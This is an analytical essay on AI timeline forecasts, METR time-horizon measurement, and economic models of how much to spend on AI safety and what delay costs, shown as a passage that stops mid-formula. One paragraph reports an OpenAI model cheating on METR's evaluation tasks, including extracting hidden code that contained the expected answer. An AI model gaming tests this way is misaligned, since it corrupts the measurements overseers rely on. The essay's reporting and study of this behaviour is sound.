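A public dispute about AI 2027 shows how much the shape of a curve can matter to a projection. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published this scenario, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, along with a model of when AI would be able to do an AI company's coding much faster and more cheaply than people. One version of the model extrapolates METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a person, so a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% means that the system succeeds at 80% of tasks that take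 a person 15 minutes.

The forecasters started from that horizon and supposed that it would first double in 4.5 months. They then gave a weight of about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings on this curve is:

*t*(*n*) = *T*₀ × (1 − (1 − *α*)ⁿ) / *α*

Here *T*₀ is the first doubling time and *α* is the 10% reduction. As *n* grows, the total approaches *T*₀/*α*, or 45 months, but never exceeds it.

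| Increase in time horizon | Doublings | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a thousandfold | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| About a millionfold | 20 | 90 months | 40 months |
| About a billionfold | 30 | 135 months | 43 months |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 months |

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the blogger titotal, argues that this curve largely determines the answer. The curve reaches whatever horizon the coding job requires within 45 months, regardless of today's horizon. Another critic had cut the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for automated coding was still 2026. The original model also fixed the reduction at 10%, so its thousands of random draws could not show how much the result depended on it.

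Past data can't settle which curve is right. According to titotal's critique, METR's data had only 11 points at the time. Two accelerating curves, each with three fitted parameters, matched the points about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible explanation for any points it missed. These curves put the arrival of automated coding anywhere from mid-2026 to never.

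In their reply, the forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data and admitted several errors. Correcting the problems that two critics had found moved one forecaster's median date from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of automated coding by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. But they defended the accelerating curve, arguing that an AI system that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. They also argued that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone.

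That last point is reasonable, but the date still depends on the curve. The case for acceleration, and so for the date, rests on a theoretical argument about what very capable AI would be like. The forecasters themselves said the recent data were weak evidence for acceleration.

The AI Futures Project released its successor model in December 2025. The new model's forecast for full automation of coding is about three to five years later than the old one's, in large part because it includes a smaller AI speedup of research before that point. It has an adjustable parameter for whether each doubling gets easier or harder, and METR reports that changing this parameter alone can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Representing the shape of the curve as a number is an improvement because readers can now test different shapes, though only those in the same family.

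### How measurement choices affect the starting point

The time horizon is itself the output of a model. METR gives each AI system about 230 tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. In March 2026, METR (2026) examined how much its results depended on choices like this one. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, because few tasks were hard enough to estimate its curve precisely.

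| Method | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12.0 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Use only private tasks and adjust for errors | 5.3 hours |

In the second row, the 50% horizon is shorter even though the record is better. A few failures on very easy tasks make the standard curve shallow. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length, but the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to over two hours. The last two changes also interact. If they had the same proportional effects together as they do separately, the 50% horizon would be about 4.6 hours, not 5.3.

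METR also fitted several other reasonable curves, and the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 between them. Most of the alternatives stayed within its published margin of error, which is often a factor of two in each direction. METR considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the shape of the curve. The length of the tasks is uncertain too. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the set's 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and had estimated the lengths of the rest.

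In June, METR (2026) found that its time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended heavily on how it counted cheating, a problem that no choice of curve could solve. The model cheated on METR's tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one case, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

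The highest of these figures, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. According to a January note by one of the researchers behind the measure (METR, 2026), horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. At that pace, going from the lowest figure to the highest would take about 16 months. A forecaster who extrapolated from this one model could therefore move every later date by more than a year just by changing how they score cheating. The same note warns that many people overstate how precise these measurements are.

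### Correlated assumptions and arbitrary ranges

Most of these methods treat assumptions as independent unless the analyst specifies otherwise, but real assumptions often move together. The illustrative developer's two growth rates are an example:

| First-decade growth | Total compute if later growth is 0% | Total compute if later growth is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $931bn | $1,397bn |
| 30% | $1,933bn | $2,971bn |

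If fast early growth is a sign of strong, lasting demand, early and later growth will tend to be high together or low together, and the total could be anywhere from $931bn to $2,971bn. If fast early growth uses up demand sooner, high early growth will tend to come with low later growth, and the range shrinks to between $1,397bn and $1,933bn, about a quarter as wide. The ranges for the two growth rates are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from how the rates are related.

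The AI 2027 forecasters made a related objection to the test with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. They think the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who assumes a much shorter horizon should also assume slower doubling at the start, which would shift the whole curve later. They don't think the horizon could be that different while the doubling speed stayed the same. The objection is fair, but the link between capability and doubling speed is another assumption that needs evidence.

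Rankings also depend on how wide a range the analyst gives each assumption. The safety share is the largest driver of the developer's safety spending when its range is 3% to 12%. If the range were 5% to 7%, safety spending would run only from $82bn to $115bn, and the share would rank last, behind both growth rates. An analyst who is overconfident about an assumption will therefore tend to conclude that it doesn't matter. Lee and Greenbaum's narrow range for building costs could lead to this mistake.

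Comparisons between inputs are also unfair if their ranges are defined differently. In its one-at-a-time test, Epoch AI moved some inputs between their values in its extreme scenarios and others between their 10th and 90th percentiles. For the way compute is spread across models, it compared 2010 with 2017, two years with very different patterns. That input ranked among the most important, but its rank may partly reflect the choice of years. Epoch AI also attributes the low rank of chip efficiency and training time to its uncertainty about investment in 2030, which it says spans a factor of about 300, but its scenarios for that year run from $30bn to $1tn, a factor of 33. An analyst can reduce these problems by defining every range the same way, such as from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and fixing the ranges before seeing the ranking.

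## Models of how much to spend on safety, and when

Sensitivity analysis shows how much the illustrative developer's safety share matters, but judging whether 6% is the right share requires a model of what safety spending achieves. Three published models of this kind cover different decisions: how much of its income a society should spend on reducing the risk from AI, how quickly charitable funders should spend their capital, and where an AI developer should find more compute for safety.

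### What share of national income is worth spending

US agencies value a life at around $10m when they write safety rules. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies that figure to the chance that AI kills everyone. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the US gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

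His model has one period, which lasts ten years in the baseline, and extinction may happen at the end of it. A typical person divides income *y* between consumption *c* and spending on risk reduction *x*, and chooses *x* to maximise:

*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *β* × *V*

Here *u* is the benefit from consumption, *δ*(*x*) is the probability of extinction, *V* is the value of life after the danger has passed, and *β* discounts the future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar does as much good in either use:

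*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *β* × *V*

Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *u*′(*c*) × *c* gives the condition for the share of income to spend, *s*:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

The elasticity *η* is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%. The last term, *v*, is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. If a life is valued at $10m and consumption is $56,000 a year, *v* is about 180. Jones first sets the other two terms deliberately low, with a risk of 1% and an elasticity of 0.01. The product of the three terms is about 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

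The full model replaces the fixed elasticity with a curve:

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*) × *δ*₀ + *φ* × *δ*₀ × e^(−*αx*)

With no spending, the risk is *δ*₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction *φ* of it, and *α* sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, *δ*₀ is 1%, *φ* is a half, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

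| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
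| A life is worth $5m | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective safety work can be a reason to spend less. If spending a year's GDP on safety removed 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, society should spend less, because it could get most of the benefit for less money.

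Society should spend nothing on safety when even the first dollar would bring less than a dollar of benefit. Jones gives an approximate test for this, which multiplies three numbers: the fraction of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years in the period, and the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the best spending is zero. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It falls to 0.6 if spending is a fifth as effective, and to 0.3 if the risk is 0.1%.

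None of the one-at-a-time changes in the table reduces the best level of spending to zero. But when Jones varied the inputs together in 10 million simulations, the best level was zero in a third of them, mostly those that combined a low risk with ineffective spending.

| Simulation | Average best spending | Cases with zero spending | Cases with at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk between 0% and 2% | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
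| The same, with modest altruism | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk between 0% and 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

The first and third rows count only people alive today. To add modest altruism, Jones includes one future generation the size of the present population. He values each future life at twice the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40, since a newborn has about twice as long to live. Together these choices triple *V*. Altruism more than halves the number of zero cases, but it can't eliminate those in which spending is ineffective.

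### A problem with the units

Jones's percentages are too high under the model's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 times annual GDP, but Jones values removing all the removable risk at only about 0.6 times annual GDP. A plan that costs more than twice what complete success would be worth can't be the best one.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The numerical solution measures income and spending over ten-year periods but measures the value of life in years of consumption. Using the same unit for both divides the benefit by ten. In the baseline, the first dollar of spending then buys about 42 cents of benefit, so optimal spending is zero. Society should spend money only if the risk is above its switching value of about 2.4%.

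The published answers would then apply to risks ten times as large. A 10% risk would justify 15.8% of GDP, and a 5% risk would justify 8.3%. Those risks match the median estimates in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, which were 5% or 10% depending on the question. With a 1% risk and one future generation, the best spending would be about 2.7% of GDP. In the first set of simulations, however, the share of cases with zero spending would rise from a third to more than four-fifths.

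A result from information security supports the correction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a finding by Gordon and Loeb from 2002: under broad assumptions, the best spending on protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. The same ceiling follows from the curve that Jones uses. If *L* is the loss that spending could prevent, *z* is spending and *a* is its effectiveness, the net benefit is:

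*L* × (1 − e^(−*az*)) − *z*

This is greatest when *z* / *L* = ln(*aL*) / (*aL*), a ratio that peaks at 1/e, or about 37%. With *L* at 0.6 of a year's GDP, the optimal *z* is at most about 0.22 of a year's GDP, or 2.2% a year for ten years, so no assumption about effectiveness could justify 15.8%.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also reach a large figure, finding that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid a risk of about 1%. They assume that AI would otherwise raise economic growth to 30% a year, which makes the future much more valuable than in Jones's model, and that the payment removes the risk completely. Their figure is therefore the most that society should pay for a guaranteed solution, and it doesn't show how much to spend on research that might fail.

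Gilson (2026) reports that Jones still recommends spending at least 1% of US GDP, more than $310bn a year, while saying that nobody can determine the right number. With consistent units, that recommendation is justified only if the risk is well above 1%, the calculation gives some weight to future generations, or spending is more effective than the baseline assumes.

### How fast funders should spend their capital

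Charitable funders have limited money and must decide how much to keep for later. Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer (2022) built a model for funders who want a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. The model combines all the funders into one, which each year can invest its money, pay for safety research, or buy influence over how companies and governments develop AI.

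The pool of money *M* and the stock of research *R* change as follows:

*M*′ = *r* × *M* − *x* − *z*

*R*′ = *x*^*η* − *λ* × *R*

The pool earns a return *r* and shrinks by research spending *x* and influence spending *z*. Research accumulates, but a fraction *λ* becomes outdated each year. Influence follows a similar equation, with an added term for rising competition. The funder maximises:

*U* = ∫ *Q*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × e^(−*dt*) d*t*

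Here *p*(*t*) is the probability that AGI arrives at time *t*, and *Q*(*t*) is the chance that it goes well, given the research and influence accumulated by then. The discount rate *d*, set at 2% a year, accounts for the risk of other disasters that would make the work useless.

Diminishing returns favour spreading the money over several years. Cook and Corlouer set *η* at 0.3 for research, so doubling a year's spending produces only 1.23 times as much research. Spending $100m in each of two years therefore produces about 1.6 times as much as spending $200m in one. But AGI might arrive before a patient funder has spent its money. In the model, influence also loses half its value in under three years and becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

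A higher investment return rewards waiting, but it also gives the funder more to spend. Cook and Corlouer assume that the funder's capital grows by 20% a year at first, with the rate falling towards 8.5%. When they assumed slower growth, the best spending rate fell but stayed above funders' actual rate, which they estimated at no more than 3% of capital a year.

The expected date of AGI has a large effect. These are the approximate average spending rates for 2022 to 2030:

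| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Safety is moderately hard | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% of capital a year | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6% to 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% to 9% |

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near, but slower spending if it is further away. Slower spending is better in the second case because the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. On the flat early part, a little more research achieves almost nothing, so the funder does better to save until it can reach the steep part.

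The best schedule usually does 5% to 15% better than spending only the investment returns. These gains are relative, so a 15% gain would raise a 20% chance of success to 23%. Cook and Corlouer also compared the best schedule with spending a constant 4% of capital a year. The gain was 39% for a moderately hard problem with AGI expected in 2030, but only 1.6% for a hard problem with AGI expected in 2050.

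These results come from single best guesses for around 40 inputs. When Cook varied nearly all of them at once, the best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year. When the rate could change in 2030, the best choice was about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. These simulations used few samples, but they suggest that the rates of 25% to 35% depend on confidence about when AGI will arrive.

The assumed starting capital was also wrong within weeks. Cook and Corlouer assumed that the funder had about $4bn for AI risk, based on about $32bn of wealth in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Starting capital affects the recommended spending rate as well as the total, since a poorer funder may need to save for longer before it can reach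 the steep part of the curve.

Cook and Corlouer also tested the effect of warning funders shortly before AGI arrived. When funders could spend 10% of their money in the last six months, the model's measure of success rose by 36%. That is more than the usual gain from choosing the best spending schedule, so knowing when AGI is close could help more than perfecting the schedule. But a reader who checked the equations found that the value of spending after the warning seemed to depend on the unit of money, which should make no difference. Cook and Corlouer replied that their main results leave the warning out.

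They consider the model's treatment of other people's research its biggest weakness. The model has no separate term for safety work that the funders don't pay for, and that work has grown a lot. By 2022 the foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had donated $243.5m to reduce AI risk since 2015. Anthropic's estimated safety compute for 2025 alone cost about as much.

### Where a developer should find more compute for safety

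In a working paper, Gan examines whether a developer that wants to do more safety work should take the compute from customers or from capability research. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the top human experts. A single developer starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

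The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. The chance of this in any month, the hazard, is:

hazard = (*h* + *k* × *F*′) × e^(−*S*)

The level of capability is *F*. Having a powerful model in use creates a danger *h* for as long as it runs, and each advance in capability adds a further danger *k*. Slower progress prolongs the exposure to *h* but leaves the total from *k* unchanged. Safety knowledge *S* reduces both. It grows at the rate:

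*S*′ = *σ* × (½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%))

The developer's safety share is *s*. Half of the learning happens without dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. The other half comes from dedicated compute, which has diminishing returns, so doubling *s* from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Gan takes the main risk figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. With the starting shares, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Gan sets *σ* so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower it to 40%. This value of *σ* makes safety research very productive. By month 18, even the original 5% share reduces the hazard by 79% compared with having no safety knowledge.

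A regulator then tries to make the catastrophe less likely, within two limits. No level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late, and customers can lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months of average service. Customers lose the full 11.5% under every plan below except the first, and none of the plans delays capability.

| Plan | Safety share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
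|---|---|---|
| No extra safety | 5% throughout | 75.00% |
| Constant | 14.77% throughout | 57.68% |
| One change | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.14% |
| Twelve stages | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.01% |

Spending more on safety at a constant rate lowers the probability by 17 percentage points. Moving that spending earlier lowers it by nearly seven more points without customers losing any more. Earlier spending works better because knowledge gained early protects against all the danger still to come, and because customers lose less when the developer has less compute and weaker models to offer them.

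The case for early spending in Gan's model comes partly from the assumption that learning depends on the share of compute spent on safety, not the amount. A 5% share at the end of the takeoff produces no more learning per month than a 5% share at the start, although it uses eight times as much compute. Gan notes that if learning also grew with the amount of compute, part of the reason for acting early could disappear. In some models of economic growth, safety should instead take a larger share as society gets richer, because extra consumption becomes less valuable. Gan's model gives customer services the same weight at every date and, in the baseline, assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff.

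### Customers or capability research

Each percentage point of compute moved from capability research to safety delays the end of the takeoff by 0.11 months, which gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. On net, moving compute from research cuts 25% more of the hazard than moving the same amount from customers. But the delay also makes customers wait longer for better models, and for any compute that the developer no longer needs for research once the takeoff ends.

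Which source is cheaper therefore depends on how much of that compute customers could use. Gan compares the fall in total hazard for each unit of lost services:

| Customers' share of compute after the takeoff | Taking compute from customers | Taking compute from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

Customers are the better source when they would receive more than 63.5% of compute after the takeoff, and capability research is better when they would receive less. With an 11.5% limit on lost services, the choice affects the final risk only slightly. Even when customers can use no more than 45% of compute, letting the regulator cut research as well lowers the final risk under the twelve-stage plan by less than one percentage point, from 51.01% to 50.10%.

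The source of compute for safety matters more when society is willing to give up more services, because each further cut hurts customers more as they have less compute left. Once the limit on lost services exceeds about 30%, taking compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could use all the compute that research releases.

Gan also shows how one inconsistent assumption can produce a large but false gain. If customers could use 93% of the compute near the end of a slowed takeoff but went back to 45% as soon as it finished, delaying the finish would benefit them. The best plan with one change would then lower the probability of catastrophe to 38.6% instead of 52.1%. The extra reduction comes entirely from the drop in customers' share when the takeoff ends. Gan identifies it as spurious and excludes it from the main results.

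### How Gan reports sensitivity

Gan's tests of the 63.5% threshold are a good example of sensitivity reporting because they show which assumptions change the conclusion and which change only the numbers.

| Assumption | Values tested | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How slowly the value of extra service declines (exponent) | 0.25 to 0.75 | 239.9% to 42.9% |
| Response of research speed to compute (elasticity) | 0.3 to 1 | 98.2% to 41.1% |
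| Capability research's share of compute | 65% to 35% | 97.4% to 46.6% |
| Length of the takeoff | 9, 18 and 36 months | 60.6%, 63.5% and 60.9% |
| Probability of catastrophe without extra safety | 5% to 90% | 63.5% throughout |

If the threshold is above 95%, capability research is the cheaper source however much compute customers could use. With the other assumptions at their baseline values, this happens when capability research takes more than 64% of compute or when the elasticity is below 0.31. When capability research takes less than 42% of compute or the elasticity is above 0.85, customers are the cheaper source even if they could never use a larger share.

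The paper's assumed 75% risk does not affect how customers and research rank as sources of safety spending, because changing it scales the hazard reduction from both in the same proportion. It does affect how much risk remains. The twelve-stage plan lowers an initial probability of 75% to 51%, and one of 25% to 13.8%. A reader who rejects the 75% can therefore still use the ranking, but not the final probabilities.

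Gan compares the switching values with real companies. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending went to something other than paying customers, and Gan concludes that on those accounts capability research should pay. But the 73% includes free users and safety work. Without them, the share is about 62% to 69%, which makes the conclusion less secure because the switching value is 64%. Gan acknowledges that the true research share could be below 64%.

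The value of services is even harder to estimate. The baseline exponent of 0.5 implies that a 1% price cut would raise demand by 2%. Gan cites short-run estimates of just over 1%, which imply an exponent near zero and a threshold far above 100%. Capability research would then be by far the cheaper source. Demand may respond more strongly over longer periods, so Gan treats the exponent as a choice and reports the result for several values.

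The tests mostly change one assumption at a time, which is their main gap. The conclusion would hold with either a research share of 60% or an elasticity of 0.4 alone, but the paper doesn't show whether it would hold with both. Each test does refit the model to match the original risk judgements, so the versions being compared share the same starting point.

The model also has limits that testing its inputs cannot remove. Gan assumes the hazard functions instead of estimating them from data. The model includes only one developer, uses the 12-month deadline to represent its rivals, and has compute growing whatever the regulator does. The plans are the best that Gan's search found, and better ones may exist. This is a working paper, and Gan discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped derive the algebra and write the code, and that Gan checked the output.

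### What safety spending buys

All three models need to know how much safety a given amount of spending buys, and none of them measures it.

| Model | Assumed return | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | A year's GDP removes half of the removable risk | The author's choice, varied from 0% to 99% |
| Cook and Corlouer | Doubling research spending produces 1.23 times as much research | A guess, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 1.52 |
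| Gan | Doubling safety compute from 5% produces about 1.2 times as much learning | An assumed curve, scaled to fit a judgement about a pause |

Cook and Corlouer's assumption about doubling is close to Gan's, but neither comes from data, so the agreement is weak support for either. The two models also convert research output into safety differently. Cook and Corlouer use an S-shaped curve, on which early research may achieve little. In Gan's model, each unit of knowledge reduces the remaining hazard by the same proportion, so the first unit achieves the most.

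The models differ most in the cost of reducing risk. In Jones's baseline, society spends 15.8% of GDP, or about $4.9tn a year for the US, and removes a third of the risk. Gan's constant plan removes 23% of the risk by moving about a tenth of one developer's compute to safety. If the developer started at Anthropic's mid-2026 spending rate of $22bn a year and doubled it every six months, the extra safety compute would cost about $11bn over 18 months. Jones's plan costs thousands of times as much. Part of the difference arises because Jones considers the risk from all AI and Gan considers one developer, but most of it comes from different assumptions about how effective safety work is.

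If safety work is very effective, the best level of spending could be low. If $11bn removed 23% of the risk, Jones's model, with a 1% risk and consistent units, would give a best total of about $120bn over ten years, or 0.04% of GDP a year, because that spending would remove most of the removable risk. With Jones's own baseline effectiveness, the best total is zero, because spending achieves too little. Only effectiveness values between these extremes can justify spending 1% or 2% of GDP.

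The effectiveness of safety research also affects where its compute should come from. If safety research is less than about 14% as productive as Gan assumes, customers become the better source, even if they could never use a larger share of compute, because slowing capability research mainly prolongs the danger. If safety research is productive but gains little from extra compute, capability research becomes the better source, because slowing it gives safety research more time, which helps more than extra compute. A developer therefore needs to know both whether safety research makes progress and how much of that progress depends on compute.

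It is also uncertain whether safety work speeds up capability. Gan tested 13 versions of how safety research might work and calculated how much worse a regulator would do by fixing the compute shares before knowing which version was true. With the baseline limit on lost services, the regulator did at most 0.15 percentage points worse if safety work did not advance capability. If safety work did advance capability and customers could use all the compute released after the takeoff, the regulator did up to 5.9 points worse. In that case safety work causes less delay, so an informed regulator could have given it a larger share of compute.

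All 13 versions in those tests keep the productivity of safety research above the level at which slowing research stops being worthwhile. The tests could therefore make productivity look unimportant, because they exclude the cases where it would matter most. Gan says that to test the model's predictions, researchers would need to measure how much particular safety work reduces the assessed hazard, not just count publications or evaluation tasks.

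The right amount of spending also depends on what others do, but each model has a single decision-maker: a typical citizen, a combined funder or a regulated developer. Gilson reports that Jones sees the competition between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company keeps racing because slowing down alone would change little. If developers cut their own safety budgets when a funder's grants rise, the extra safety work would be smaller than the grants, even if each dollar of research were as effective as the model assumed.

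## What it costs to adjust late

Organisations can use models of safety spending to plan a good schedule, but one that has fallen behind also needs to know what catching up will cost. Governments have a standard way to calculate this, because public debts and pension shortfalls usually get more expensive to fix the longer a government waits. The same method works for AI budgets, though it covers only financial costs.

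### The fiscal gap

The fiscal gap is the constant change in taxes or spending that would bring a government's debt to a chosen target by a chosen year. The measure goes back at least to a 1994 paper by the economist Alan Auerbach, which the US National Academies cite when they describe it.

Two things change a government's debt as a share of GDP. Interest raises the share if the interest rate is higher than the growth rate of GDP, and the primary deficit adds to it. The primary deficit is all spending except interest, minus revenue. Each year:

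*d*(*t*) = *R* × *d*(*t* − 1) + *p*(*t*)

Here *d* is debt and *p* is the primary deficit, both as shares of GDP, and *R* is (1 + interest rate) / (1 + GDP growth rate). Suppose the government cuts the primary deficit by a constant share of GDP, Δ, in every year from *b* to the target year *T*. The cut in the last year lowers the final debt by Δ. The cut one year earlier lowers it by Δ × *R*, because it also saves a year of interest, and so on back to year *b*. If debt would otherwise end up above the target by an amount *E*, the fiscal gap is:

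Δ = *E* / (1 + *R* + *R*² + … + *R*^(*T* − *b*))

When the interest rate equals the growth rate, *R* is 1 and the denominator is the number of years. A later start leaves fewer years in the sum, so the yearly change has to be larger.

*An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook* (Auerbach and Gale, 2026) applies the measure to the US. Under current law, federal debt rises from 99% of GDP to 175% in 2056. Keeping it at 99% would take tax increases or spending cuts of 2.33% of GDP a year from 2027, or about $707bn in today's economy. The formula roughly reproduces this. Spreading the 76 points of excess debt over 30 years gives 2.5% of GDP a year, and the interest saved brings it down to 2.33%.

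| Target for 2056 | Change needed from 2027, share of GDP | Change needed from 2032 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt of 99% of GDP | 2.33% | 2.82% | 21% |
| Debt of 150% of GDP | 0.77% | 0.93% | 21% |
| Interest payments of 3.2% of GDP | 2.92% | 3.53% | 21% |
| Debt of 99%, if Congress also extends temporary tax cuts and maintains services | 3.43% | 4.14% | 21% |

A five-year delay raises every figure by 21%, even though the largest gap is more than four times the smallest. The percentage is the same because dividing the later figure by the earlier one cancels *E*, leaving only the dates and the interest rate. Making the change over 25 years instead of 30 accounts for 20 of the 21 percentage points. An analyst can therefore estimate the percentage increase from a delay before anyone agrees on the size of the gap.

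The longer reform is delayed, the more each year of delay costs. The Treasury Department's *An Unsustainable Fiscal Path* puts the 75-year fiscal gap at 4.7% of GDP if reform starts in 2026, 5.6% if it starts in 2036 and 6.9% if it starts in 2046. The first ten years of delay add 0.9 percentage points and the next ten add 1.3.

The Treasury's 4.7% of GDP is equivalent to a quarter of all federal revenue over the period, so expressing these changes as shares of GDP can make them sound small. *America's Fiscal Future*, from the Government Accountability Office, estimates that waiting until 2037 would require 42% more revenue or 31% less spending in each year until 2056.

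Closing the gap brings debt to the target only in the target year, and in all of Auerbach and Gale's scenarios debt starts rising again afterwards. Setting a later target date to allow a full 30 years doesn't avoid the cost of delay, because deficits are growing. Auerbach and Gale also stress that a constant change is just a convenient way to express the size of the gap and not necessarily the best policy. *The Fiscal Gap* (2023), from the Concord Coalition, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, adds that the calculation doesn't adequately account for the path of future deficits. Two governments can have the same gap even if one faces its worst deficits next year and the other in 2050.

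The published costs of delay may also be too low. Auerbach and Gale, like the Treasury, assume that the economy performs the same no matter when reform happens. The Treasury warns that a long delay could raise interest rates and slow growth, which would widen the gap.

### Acting now or when the reserves run out

Social Security, the US public pension and disability programme, gets most of its income from a payroll tax of 12.4% of earnings and covers the shortfall from its reserves. The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) projects that the combined reserves will run out in 2034. The programme can't borrow, so without a change before then it could pay only 83% of the benefits the law promises.

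The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026) describes what it would take to keep the programme solvent for 75 years if Congress acted at once and if it waited until 2034.

| Change needed | In 2026 | In 2034 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the payroll tax rate | 4.25 points | 4.90 points | 15% |
| Or cut in all scheduled benefits | 25.2% | 28.5% | 13% |

The tax rate would rise to 16.65% with immediate action and to 17.30% with a delay. Collecting the extra tax over 67 years instead of 75 would by itself make the increase 12% larger. Most of the remaining difference comes from interest, since money that the programme collects early has longer to earn it.

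A 15% increase is modest for eight years of delay, but the Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026) gives other reasons to act soon that the tax rate doesn't capture. It points out that late changes are spread over fewer years and fewer generations. People who retire and die before 2034 would pay nothing towards the solution, and younger workers would pay more. The report also argues that early action leaves a wider range of solutions and gives the public time to prepare.

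A reader could also easily mistake a change in the forecast for the cost of delay. The immediate tax rise was 3.65 points in the 2025 report and went up by 0.60 points in a single year, almost as much as the 0.65 points that waiting until 2034 would add. The programme's 75-year deficit also grew by 0.60 points, from 3.82% to 4.42% of taxable earnings. Moving the period forward by a year explains only 0.07 points of that growth, while demographic changes, mainly lower fertility and immigration, account for 0.44. Treating the whole 0.60-point increase as the cost of a year's delay would overstate that cost more than eightfold.

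Uncertainty about the assumptions is even larger. Under the Trustees' low-cost assumptions, the deficit is 0.64% of taxable earnings and the reserves run out in 2048. Under their high-cost assumptions, the deficit is 9.42% and the reserves run out in 2032. The Trustees consider outcomes this good or this bad unlikely, but a report that gave the cost of delay to two decimal places without this range would look much more precise than it is.

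### Raising the safety share late

The same reasoning applies to a target for safety spending. Suppose the illustrative developer wants safety to make up 12% of its total compute spending over 20 years, but it starts with a share of 6%. If it waits before changing, the share it needs afterwards is:

*c* = *g* + (*g* − *s*) × *A* / *B*

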